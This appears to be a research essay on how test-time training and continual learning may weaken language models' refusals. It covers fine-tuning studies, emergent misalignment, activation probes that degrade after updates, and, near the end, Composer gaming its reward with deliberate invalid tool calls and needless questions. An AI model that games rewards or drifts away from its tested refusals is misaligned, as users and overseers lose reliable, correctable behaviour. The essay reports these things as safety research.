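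The first well-known evidence that this happens to refusals came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In one experiment, they trained two chat models for one pass on ordinary, harmless instruction data, then gave them 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. The share of replies with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage. More passes did not always do so, perhaps because an overfitted model is also worse at answering harmful requests.

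Both of those models are old, but later ones have the same weakness. When Guo and colleagues trained the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training took 25 steps, with five passes through the examples in batches of 20. Llama also lost some general knowledge. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, while Qwen's fell by less than five points.

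The overlap between tasks in the example above explains part of this result. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful training data, then trained Llama only on the 100 that matched least. The model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Selecting the training text carefully therefore reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

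"Forgetting" may be a misleading word for the loss of refusals, because the model seems to keep most of what it needs to refuse. In the damaged models, training on only 10 examples of refusals brought unsafe answers back to zero. After a longer run on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from an undamaged model into a damaged one as it began its reply, which restored 96.9% of refusal's normal lead over compliance. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models that take spoken input. Harmless training suppressed their refusals but left the detection of harm intact, and in the worst case 87% of harmful requests succeeded. To find out whether an update has damaged refusals, researchers have to check whether the model still refuses, because a model that can still label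 a request as harmful may answer it anyway.

### Why some training methods forget less

How much a model forgets depends on where its training text comes from. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They trained models on one task and measured the average drop in performance on others, including two sets of safety tests.

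Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 25.5 points on an arithmetic game but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning improved it by 60.4 points on the game without lowering that average. The gap in losses was smaller when the models were trained to follow instructions, at 27.8 points for supervised fine-tuning and 3.4 for reinforcement learning. These averages don't show how much of the loss was in refusals.

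To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the reinforcement learning method one at a time. The penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases, and so did the way the method compares answers with each other. The method limited forgetting because the model trained on its own current output. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the original model had written before training began caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing.

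Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to end up at one close to where it started. Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counts as correct for any even digit, so the network can solve the task with only small changes to its outputs. Supervised labels instead force one arbitrary choice, which may be far from the network's original outputs. They measured this distance as the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy network and 71% in language models. When they designed labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

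The relationship looks weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation was 0.52. In one comparison, the model with the larger divergence had forgotten less.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can learn more safely from its own output than from the internet or from other agents' experience. In the closed loops of Luo and colleagues, training on its own text ruined a model's predictions. The two findings seem to conflict, but Luo's model trained on everything it wrote, while in the reinforcement learning experiments the questions came from a fixed dataset and a reward separated correct answers from wrong ones. Even a very simple filter can be enough. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the model's correct answers, and it preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning.

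Most test-time updates have neither advantage. When an end-to-end model reads a user's files, it trains on text that it did not write, as in supervised fine-tuning. When it trains on its own replies, nothing checks whether they were good. Based on these results, we would expect such updates to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. But the results all come from ordinary training runs, whose weight changes were permanent.

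### Do a few small steps resemble fine-tuning?

The number of steps doesn't distinguish test-time updates from the fine-tuning that damages refusals. The table compares Guo and colleagues' experiments with three methods for updating weights at inference. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

| Procedure | Steps | Weights that change | Training text | Harmful requests answered, before and after |
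|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B (Guo and colleagues) | 25 | All | 100 harmless requests with answers | 6.2%, 75.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of the same model | About 20 | Small added matrices | The same | 6.2%, 2.4% |
| Query-side TTT | 32 | Query side of attention | Passages from the prompt | – |
| End-to-end test-time training | 128 in a 128,000-token session | MLP layers in the last quarter of blocks | The whole session | – |
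| *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* | One calculation | MLP down-projection in six or seven layers | Up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt | – |

The LoRA result is the best argument that small updates are harmless, but it also suggests that restricting an update may only delay the damage. After about as many steps as full fine-tuning, the model refused slightly more often than before. This protection wore off with more data. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the LoRA version of Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 answered only 9.1%, so the length of the delay could depend on the model. Changes would also have more time to accumulate if the model carried them into later requests than if it discarded them after each one.

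Query-side TTT looks fairly safe compared with the full fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues used, because its learning rate is a fifth of theirs and it leaves the MLP layers alone. End-to-end training is harder to judge because it updates whole MLP layers in the part of the network where Guo and colleagues located the damage. After their harmless fine-tuning, refusals had become 11 times as sensitive to small weight changes in the last layer's down-projection, while sensitivity for science questions had risen by only a fifth. The update in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* also changes down-projections, but across the network.

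The form of the text may matter as well. The fine-tuning examples all consisted of a request followed by a helpful answer, as does the transcript of a long coding session, unlike a novel. If a model learns from hundreds of such exchanges that requests lead to compliance, a coding assistant might be more at risk of forgetting than a model that summarizes books. None of these studies tested this.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested per-request adaptation directly and found that adapting on the prompt alone weakened refusals in several smaller models but barely weakened them in larger ones.

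Developers can't rule out forgetting by showing that an update was small. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several measures of how far the weights had moved, and in the toy network these explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The network sometimes forgot after a small movement and sometimes didn't after a large one. KL divergence predicted forgetting much better, but it would be hard to interpret for a model that stores its context in its weights, because such a model is supposed to change its predictions as it reads. A high divergence on the session's own text could mean that the model has remembered the session well, lost something from training, or both.

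General benchmarks don't settle the question either. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* reports that average scores on common-sense and knowledge tests moved by about one point or less on all four models. The researchers tested the models after the extra training, apparently without the prompt-specific update. The scores show that the extra training did little harm to general knowledge, but they don't show the effect of an update.

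### Designs that protect trained knowledge

To guard against forgetting, Tandon and colleagues add a second MLP layer to each updated block. This layer stays fixed and stores trained knowledge. They made the MLP layers narrower throughout the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Their main ablations vary the attention window, the batch size and the number of updated layers, so they don't show how much the fixed MLP layer helps.

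A fixed store keeps its contents, but those contents may not determine the output. All the layers in a transformer add their results to a running total, and later layers receive only the total. Suppose the fixed MLP adds 2 units in favour of refusing a request and the updated MLP adds 1 unit in favour of complying. The model refuses. If updates raise the updated MLP's contribution to 3, the model complies, even though the fixed MLP still contributes the same amount. Something close to this happened in the damaged models of Guo and colleagues, which kept their signal for refusal but complied anyway. The fixed MLP may work better for facts, which the model can still use as long as no other contribution strongly opposes them.

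The outer loop is a more promising safeguard because end-to-end training optimizes the starting weights W₀ to predict well after the updates. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from weights that were not trained for further change. If an update tended to destroy something useful for prediction, the outer loop would move W₀ toward weights where the update did less harm. These models' low test loss on long books suggests that this helps. The models that Guo and colleagues damaged had no such preparation, so their results may well overstate the risk.

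However, such training protects only what its objective includes. Tandon and colleagues minimize only the next-token loss, so refusals count only so far as they help to predict web pages and books. Developers who wanted to protect them could add a second term:

prediction loss after the updates + λ × refusal loss after the updates

Computing the refusal loss would involve letting the model update on a long, harmless session, then giving it harmful requests and penalizing compliance. λ sets how much this loss counts. Tandon and colleagues did not try this method, but Qi and colleagues point to earlier work on smaller models that used a related one to make harmful fine-tuning harder.

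The order of training also matters. If developers trained a model end to end and then taught it to refuse with ordinary post-training, which keeps the fast weights at W₀, they would optimize refusals for the first 1,000 tokens of a session and leave them untested for the rest. To cover the rest, post-training would have to run the inner loop too, which would make it slower and more expensive.

Mixing a few refusals into the text the model trains on during use would take less compute. The evidence that this would work is encouraging but incomplete. Guo and colleagues repaired their models with 10 examples, but in a separate round of training after the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the harmless data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 gave no further improvement. Both rates are far above the model's original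 5.5%.

Even an objective that includes refusals would cover only the kinds of session that the developers simulate. Luo and colleagues' end-to-end models had learned to update on human-written text, and the closed loop still damaged the ability that the outer loop had optimized.

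## Does drift stay inside the module that is updated?

Drift probably doesn't stay inside the updated module. If only one module can change during use, all the changed weights are inside it, but every later layer uses its output. Confining the updates still has some appeal. Suppose the coding assistant can change only a memory module or a few MLP layers while it works. If it started editing files outside the payments directory, its developers would know which weights to inspect and could restore them without touching the rest.

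Some proposals for safer continual learning rely on this kind of separation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring "stable" components that encode safety behaviours and separate "plastic" components that learn during use. It also suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state and logging what it learns. The LessWrong essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours memories that can be detached from the main model and updates that people can roll back. How well such a separation would work depends partly on where in the model its refusals and character are encoded.

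### Where refusals and personas appear

Researchers often look for a trait as a direction in the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers add to. To find a refusal direction, they subtract one average from another:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Removing r from the activations tends to make a model answer harmful requests, and adding it tends to make the model refuse.

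A direction found at one layer may have been produced by earlier layers. By layer 15, for example, 31 components have written to the residual stream: the embedding, and the attention and MLP parts of 15 earlier layers. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that steering the outputs of a subset of these components had the same effect as steering the whole stream. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such interventions more cautiously, to test whether a direction is relevant to refusals, not to establish that it causes them.

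### Small changes with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task also behaves badly on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

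The effect varies between models. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. With similar code presented as teaching material, 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned, so it is far from certain that updating on a buggy codebase would make a coding assistant misaligned.

A very small weight change can be enough. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in the same model with a single rank-one adapter, trained on risky financial advice. Such an adapter adds the product of two vectors, baᵀ, to a weight matrix W:

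(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + b(a·x)

The adapter adds baᵀ to the weights, so for any input x it can only change the output by a multiple of b, (a·x)b. In-Place Test-Time Training adds a term of the same form, vzᵀ, for each token it reads. The form of a test-time update therefore doesn't rule out broad misalignment, although the text the model reads and the size of the update may make it unlikely.

Rao and colleagues also found that the results depended on superficial features of the data. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the safe answers were about as long as the risky ones. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, but in this study such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Developers might therefore be unable to tell from a small module's weights whether the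 model had become misaligned.

### Represented there, or only changeable there?

Three studies tried to reduce emergent misalignment by intervening on specific parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They copied the output of each of 368 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those from the original model.

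In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) intervened during training instead. They found 20 internal features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could cause and repair misalignment, and penalised shifts in them in the misaligned direction.

Nadaf looked for persona directions before any harmful training. The model read the same text twice, once after being told that the speaker was reckless and once after being told that the speaker was cautious, and Nadaf took the difference between the two sets of activations.

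| Intervention | Misaligned answers, without and with it | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring five attention heads after training (Haseeb and Tahir) | Medicine: 38.9%, 22.9%; finance: 50.7%, 12.5%; sports: 41.7%, 11.1% | Where misalignment can be reduced |
| Penalising 20 features during training, with later layers frozen (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | 38%, 3% | Where misalignment can be blocked, at least for one pass through the data |
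| Removing persona directions from the activations during training (Nadaf) | 27.7%, 0.0% | Which representation misalignment needs in order to form |
| Stopping the weights from updating along the same directions (Nadaf) | 26.7%, 26.6% | Blocking these weight changes doesn't prevent misalignment |

The studies used different questions and judges, so their rates are not comparable with each other.

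Nadaf provides the best evidence about where the trait is represented. Adding the persona directions to the activations of the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, so the directions can produce the behaviour as well as prevent it. But the same directions didn't help identify which weight changes to block. Nadaf concludes that training writes the trait through other directions in the weights. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments trained different sets of matrices. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the method may have blocked more than broad misalignment.

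The attention-head results are weaker evidence about representation. Haseeb and Tahir point out that the misaligned direction is easy to follow in the layer they used for tracing, but misalignment may not begin there. They also ranked only attention heads, although the training had changed MLP layers too.

Even when blocking misalignment works at first, the effect may not last. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned even with every layer after layer 20 frozen, apparently through other features at layer 20 or earlier. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) cites an older example of a similar gap between finding a behaviour and controlling it. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing where a model computes something does not predict where editing its weights will work.

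All three interventions act around the middle of the network, while Tandon and colleagues update the last quarter. Their updates could still affect a persona, because late layers can change what a model does with a signal from the middle, as Guo and colleagues showed with their damaged models.

The method of updating also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training small adapters on insecure code moved Qwen2.5's activations toward a misaligned persona, while fully fine-tuning the model moved them away from it. Since the two methods had opposite effects, we can't safely use either to predict what a test-time update would do.

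### A two-layer example

A small example shows how a change in one layer can alter a decision made in another. Suppose the residual stream carries a number h for how harmful a request looks. A module that can change during use adds −wt, where t is how much the request looks like ordinary coding work and w is the module's only fast weight. A frozen layer reads the total, u, and computes a refusal score:

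u = h − wt

score = 4u − 2

The model refuses when the score is positive. At the start of a session w is 0.1, and after a long stretch of coding work it is 0.6.

| Request | Start of session (w = 0.1) | Later (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, worded as a coding task (h = 1, t = 1) | u = 0.9, score = 1.6, refuses | u = 0.4, score = −0.4, complies |
| Harmful request unrelated to code (h = 1, t = 0) | u = 1, score = 2, refuses | u = 1, score = 2, refuses |

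The frozen layer still multiplies by 4 and subtracts 2, but its decision about malware has changed because its input changed. A safety test with only requests unrelated to code would have missed this.

A researcher could also wrongly conclude that the frozen layer was damaged, because copying that layer's original output back in would make the model refuse again. The same caution applies to the final-layer repair by Guo and colleagues, because the damage may have begun earlier.

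In this example, a drift limit would have to cap the module's output, because a large t could make wt large even if w were capped. If developers cap the output at 0.4, u cannot fall below 0.6 for either request, and the score stays at 0.4 or higher. An output cap gives a weaker guarantee in a deep network. Five frozen layers that each doubled a change would make it 32 times as large, so a limit tight enough to guarantee refusals might leave the module little room to learn.

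In a real model, the change also spreads to later tokens, because frozen attention layers compute keys and values from the altered residual stream and later tokens attend to them.

### Can a memory module change enough to matter?

A module might be so weak that its updates hardly affect the rest of the model. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tested something close to this in *Titans Revisited*. Because the Titans code had not been released, they built a small version and trained it to fill in missing words in news articles, using 30% of the articles for training and keeping 60% for testing. They then froze everything except the memory, which they continued to update with its own key-value loss.

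Over 50 epochs (passes through the data), accuracy and a related score changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that performance slowly got worse. Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers may have kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. They conclude that updating the memory alone is not enough for meaningful learning at test time.

If the same is true of larger models, drift through such a module may be unlikely, because an update that can't improve word prediction may also be unable to alter a refusal. But this experiment is weak evidence about larger models. In the main word-prediction test, the model got 5.5% of the missing words right, and removing the memory lowered this only to 5.2%, so even a large change to the memory could hardly have moved the score. The model also had no trained refusals or assistant character to lose.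 In the original Titans experiments, by contrast, much larger models used the same kind of memory to find details in long texts.

The slow decline after 50 epochs suggests that updates confined to a memory can do harm if they accumulate, although this took far more repetition than a normal session involves. An average accuracy score could hide a more specific change, just as the two-layer model still refused one of its two harmful requests.

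### Updating only a few memory slots

There is better evidence that restricting updates can protect other abilities. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced the MLP in layer 12 of a 22-layer model with a memory of one million slots. The model had 1.3 billion parameters, and each token read only 32 slots for each of the memory's four heads. They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. For each fact, they updated the 500 slots that it used most heavily compared with ordinary text. They ranked the slots by

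share of current reads × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text they compared against and b is how many of those batches used the slot. They used 1,000 batches. A slot that appeared in all of them scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. For a slot that appeared in none, the logarithm is about 6.9, so the method is much more likely to update it.

After the model learned the new facts, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models and also found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

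Lin and colleagues' method reduced forgetting by not updating slots that serve many purposes. When they updated every slot that the new facts used, the model forgot more, even though the changes were still confined to one module.

Lin and colleagues tested facts and general abilities, not refusals. Their ranking could put refusals at risk because it protects only slots that ordinary text uses often. Web pages contain few examples of assistants refusing requests, so the ranking might leave a slot used mainly for refusals unprotected. Judging from the formula, adding refusals to the comparison text might fix this.

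Restricting updates to certain layers has worked less consistently. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained agents on corrections from an overseer, using adapters either in all layers or only in the layers that seemed responsible for the mistakes. For the Qwen model, the restricted version covered layers 24 to 31 and had 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. Across five model families, the researchers found no simple rule for when restriction helped.

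Information stored in one place can also have wide effects because many later steps use it. In the memory model of *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), a single location largely controlled each fact, and the model used that location again when the fact was one step in a longer chain of reasoning. If the coding assistant stored the wrong limits for its task in such a memory, every decision that relied on those limits could be wrong, and correcting that one entry might fix them all.

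### Would resetting the module undo the drift?

Restoring the module's starting weights removes everything the updates stored there, including whatever the assistant had learned about the codebase. Developers would usually prefer to remove only the drift, but this is much harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of already misaligned models, and none removed the misalignment.

One edit subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions. That part made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. Another edit tried to stop the weights from writing along those directions. When Nadaf then pushed the activations toward the persona, a push no stronger than before the edit was enough to bring the misalignment back. All three edits translated persona directions into weight changes in the same way, so a different method might still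 work.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. If the updates are also hard to interpret, developers can't just remove the unwanted memories. A detachable module avoids part of this problem because developers can remove the whole module. They could also save a copy after each update and restore the last one from before the drift, if they can tell when it began.

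Resetting the weights mid-session would leave other traces of the drift. The cache would still hold keys and values computed while the module was altered, and the transcript would still contain the assistant's out-of-scope edits. A frozen part of the model could imitate those edits, as frozen-weight models do. To undo the drift more fully, the operator would also have to clear the context and probably reverse the edits in the codebase, since the assistant could read them again.

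### Would existing detectors still work?

Many safety detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, updated the models and retested the same probes. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. After LoRA updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 14% it ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable.

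AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes related to refusals. These figures cover all the updates tested, including ones that only compressed the weights. Refusal probes may be less stable in other models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUC after small updates that trained the model on refusals.

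The information usually survived in the updated models, but in a different form. In a sample of Duan's cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without labelled examples by running the same prompts through the old and updated models, then fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a separate test, this method repaired all 111 probes that needed it.

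Such a map might soon become inaccurate in a model that updates its weights every 1,000 tokens. Each session would produce different weights, so the operator might have to refit the map repeatedly for every user. Developers could instead train the probes on activations from many points in long sessions, so that they stay accurate as the weights change. Neither approach has been tested on a model of this kind.

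Confining updates to late layers would help some detectors. In Tandon and colleagues' design, the first three quarters of the blocks never change, so they produce the same activations for the same text throughout a session. A probe there could keep detecting harmful requests, but it couldn't detect how the updates had changed the later layers. A probe in the later layers could detect those changes, but they might also make it unreliable. Designs with a memory in every layer have few places, if any, where a probe would be unaffected.

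Developers of a new architecture may be able to reuse some findings about transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a shared representation of refusal in transformers and in models that carry information forward through a recurrent state. The best place to detect it differed between architectures, so detectors had to be re-estimated for each one. None of these models took gradient steps during use, but the recurrent ones are fairly similar to key-value layers, which are a form of linear attention.

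The Oxford essay suggests going further and checking the model's internal features after every update. If researchers knew the 50 features that implement refusal, for example, they could monitor those instead of testing huge numbers of prompts. This would take little enough compute to do often, but it could miss changes in other features. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu held down 20 features linked to misalignment, the behaviour returned with more training through features that were not on their list.

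## How much depends on whether the changed weights are kept?

Whether a model keeps its changed weights probably matters more for drift than which architecture it uses. If a coding assistant discards its test-time updates when a session closes, it starts the next session from the weights its developers tested. If it keeps them, small changes can add up over months, and one user's sessions can affect another's. Most published test-time training methods discard their updates, so they provide little direct evidence about this slower drift.

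### Resetting is the operator's choice

A neural memory module can keep its updates between sessions. For example, an operator could save the fast weights of a Titans memory when a session closes and load them the next morning. That would turn reset updates into carried ones without changing the architecture. An ordinary transformer can also carry updates if the operator never undoes the training steps.

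Researchers usually reset the weights. Antonelli and colleagues restore the original weights after each generation and describe this as standard practice. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns this way disappears with the context.

Resetting the weights limits how long drift can last, but not how severe it can become. Adapting to a single request weakened refusals in some of the models that Antonelli and colleagues tested, so a model could give a harmful answer even if its weights were reset after every request. Sessions also have no natural length, and a coding agent that works for three weeks without a reset accumulates updates for that whole time.

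Resetting also affects what evaluators can test. We wrote a frozen-weight model's output as f(c; W), where c is the context. With reset updates, the weights at any moment depend only on the starting weights W₀ and the context, so the output is

f(c; U(W₀, c))

where U stands for the update rule. Only c varies. Evaluators can run a long session with the updates switched on and, apart from random sampling, get the same model that a user would get. With carried updates, the output is

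f(c; U(W₀, h, c))

where h is everything the model has trained on since its release. Evaluators can't reproduce h in advance, because it doesn't exist yet.

### How small updates add up

Suppose each update moves the weights by a distance s. If n updates all point in the same direction, they move the weights by n × s. If their directions are random, they partly cancel. The squared distance from the start is then n × s² on average, so the typical distance is √n × s. After 10,000 updates, the weights have moved 10,000 × s in the first case and about 100 × s in the second.

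An end-to-end model makes 128 updates in a session of 128,000 tokens, so 10,000 updates take about 78 sessions. The software team in our example would take from January to June to reach that number with three such sessions a week.

Decay changes the result. Suppose the model shrinks its memory by 1% before adding each update u:

Mₜ = 0.99Mₜ₋₁ + uₜ

After 100 further steps, an update keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its effect. Updates of size s in the same direction add up to s(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), which never exceeds s/0.01 = 100s.

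| Updates kept | Same direction | Random directions | Same direction, 1% decay | Random directions, 1% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one request with query-side TTT) | 32s | 5.7s | 27.5s | 4.9s |
| 128 (one long end-to-end session) | 128s | 11.3s | 72.4s | 6.8s |
| 10,000 (about 78 such sessions) | 10,000s | 100s | 100s | 7.1s |

Real updates probably fall between these extremes. For example, each update might have a small component, 1% of s, that always points toward fewer refusals, while the rest is random. After one long session, the consistent part would have moved the weights 1.28s and the random part 11.3s, so a researcher would have trouble noticing the trend. Both parts would reach 100s after 10,000 updates, and after a million the consistent part would be ten times as large as the random part. With 1% decay, the consistent part would never exceed 1s and would stay smaller than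 the random part.

Pooling updates from many users has a similar effect to waiting longer. Different developers' habits push the shared weights in different directions, so their effects tend to cancel. Preferences that most users share, possibly including a dislike of being refused, do not cancel.

These figures describe distance in the weights, which the self-training experiments showed to be only a rough guide to behaviour.

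### What decay pulls toward

The decay in this rule, like the decay gate in Titans, pulls the memory toward zero rather than toward its trained starting weights, so it erases those weights at the same rate as it erases old updates. Suppose the starting memory has a size of 500s and the updates roughly cancel. After 500 steps, only about 3s of the starting memory is left, so the module has moved nearly 500s from its tested state while learning almost nothing.

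If the starting memory helps the model refuse harmful requests, a long, harmless session could weaken refusals through decay alone. The outer loop can prepare a model for decay within its training sequences, but not for decay over months of continuous use.

A different rule would pull the memory back to its starting value M₀:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + 0.01(M₀ − Mₜ₋₁) + uₜ

Here the memory stays within 100s of M₀, whatever the updates contain. It would still forget old sessions, so developers would give up long-term learning to limit drift.

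Behrouz and colleagues describe learning rules with a retention term, such as ||Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁||², which penalises distance from the memory's previous state. Such a term makes each step smaller, but 10,000 small steps in one direction can still move the memory far from where it started.

### Experiments that kept the updates

Two of the agent experiments described earlier come close to comparing resetting updates with keeping them. Wang and colleagues reset their adapter after every household task, and the updates helped. Luo and colleagues let an agent keep its updates from task to task, and in several runs it could no longer complete unfamiliar tasks. Keeping the updates may have caused the difference, but the experiments also used different models, and Wang and colleagues gave repeated phrases less weight.

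Fine-tuning a model on a sequence of tasks also carries weight updates from each task to the next. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) investigated which training examples cause alignment to drift in this setting. Filtering out examples with large gradients preserved alignment well in Qwen models and modestly in LLaMA-3.1, regardless of task order. The filter increased computation by 51%.

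This result could be a problem for Titans, whose memory changes most when the gradient is large. If the examples that damage alignment most also produce large gradients, a Titans memory would store them most strongly. But the two gradients come from different losses, one for a small memory and one for a whole language model, so the connection is speculative.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes constraining both the weights and the activations during fine-tuning. Constraining only the activations still lets the weights move and change the underlying computation. If a model keeps its weight updates from one input to the next, a developer who monitors only its activations might therefore miss changes that affect its behaviour on later inputs.

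### Memories that change at different speeds

Nested Learning makes the difference between reset and carried updates a matter of degree. Behrouz and colleagues point out that in an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every new token while the MLP layers never change during use. They add intermediate rates with a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals. For example, if three blocks updated every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, they would change 128 times, 12 times and once in a session of 128,000 tokens.

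The slower blocks are supposed to protect against forgetting. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it. The knowledge can also return to the fast block, because training connects the blocks through their starting weights. This might help a model recover a refusal it had briefly lost, but it might also bring back an unwanted habit after the operator resets the fast block, if the habit has already reached a slower one.

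In one version of the design, each block returns to its starting weights when its own context ends, and the next slower level learns what those starting weights should be. If the slower level keeps learning during use, each reset restores a slightly different model. Developers who relied on resets would have to make sure that the starting weights had not changed.

Hope, the architecture that Behrouz and colleagues build from these ideas, adds a memory that generates its own step size and decay rate. The components that generate them also change as the model reads. In the earlier arithmetic, lowering the decay rate from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise the limit on same-direction updates from 100s to 1,000s, so a limit that the developers calculated before release might not hold for long.

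Behrouz and colleagues also adapted two Llama 3 models to use blocks with different update rates, with 15 billion tokens of further training. On three tests in which new categories of text arrive over time, the adapted models were more accurate than in-context learning and the other continual-learning methods tested. The evaluations cover knowledge, recall and language skills, so they don't show whether slow blocks preserve refusals or how long an unwanted habit would last.

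### Composer and deployment in 2026

Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer comes closer to carried updates in commercial use, although Cursor tests each version before release. The method needs no special memory. Cursor described it in March 2026, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science. The later Composer 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time.

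Jackson and colleagues report modest improvements to Composer 1.5 in tests with users. The number of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. None of these figures measures refusals or whether Composer stays within its assigned scope.

The retraining also produced unwanted behaviors. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began to ask needless questions, which the developers noticed when the share of responses containing edits fell.

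Jackson and colleagues argue that such habits are easier to catch with real users than with simulated users, because people who want their work done will object. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less reassuring when a model stops refusing harmful requests. Someone who asks for malware and receives it has no reason to complain, and their feedback could even reward the change.

Some features of the method should reduce forgetting. Composer learns almost entirely from its own recent output and receives rewards for it, which resembles the reinforcement learning that did little damage to other abilities in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Cursor also has to use large batches because the feedback is noisy. These average out the quirks of individual users but preserve any bias the users share.

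The tests before each release can still miss a slow change. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days. If each version refused harmful requests 0.1 percentage points less often than the last, the refusal rate would fall by 14.4 points in total. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor might never see a significant drop. Comparing each version with the first as well would reveal the trend.

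It is hard to tell how widely companies use carried updates in late 2026. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. By November, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok in its menu of models, which leaves it unclear whether Cursor is still retraining Composer.

### Why agents that keep learning might change their goals

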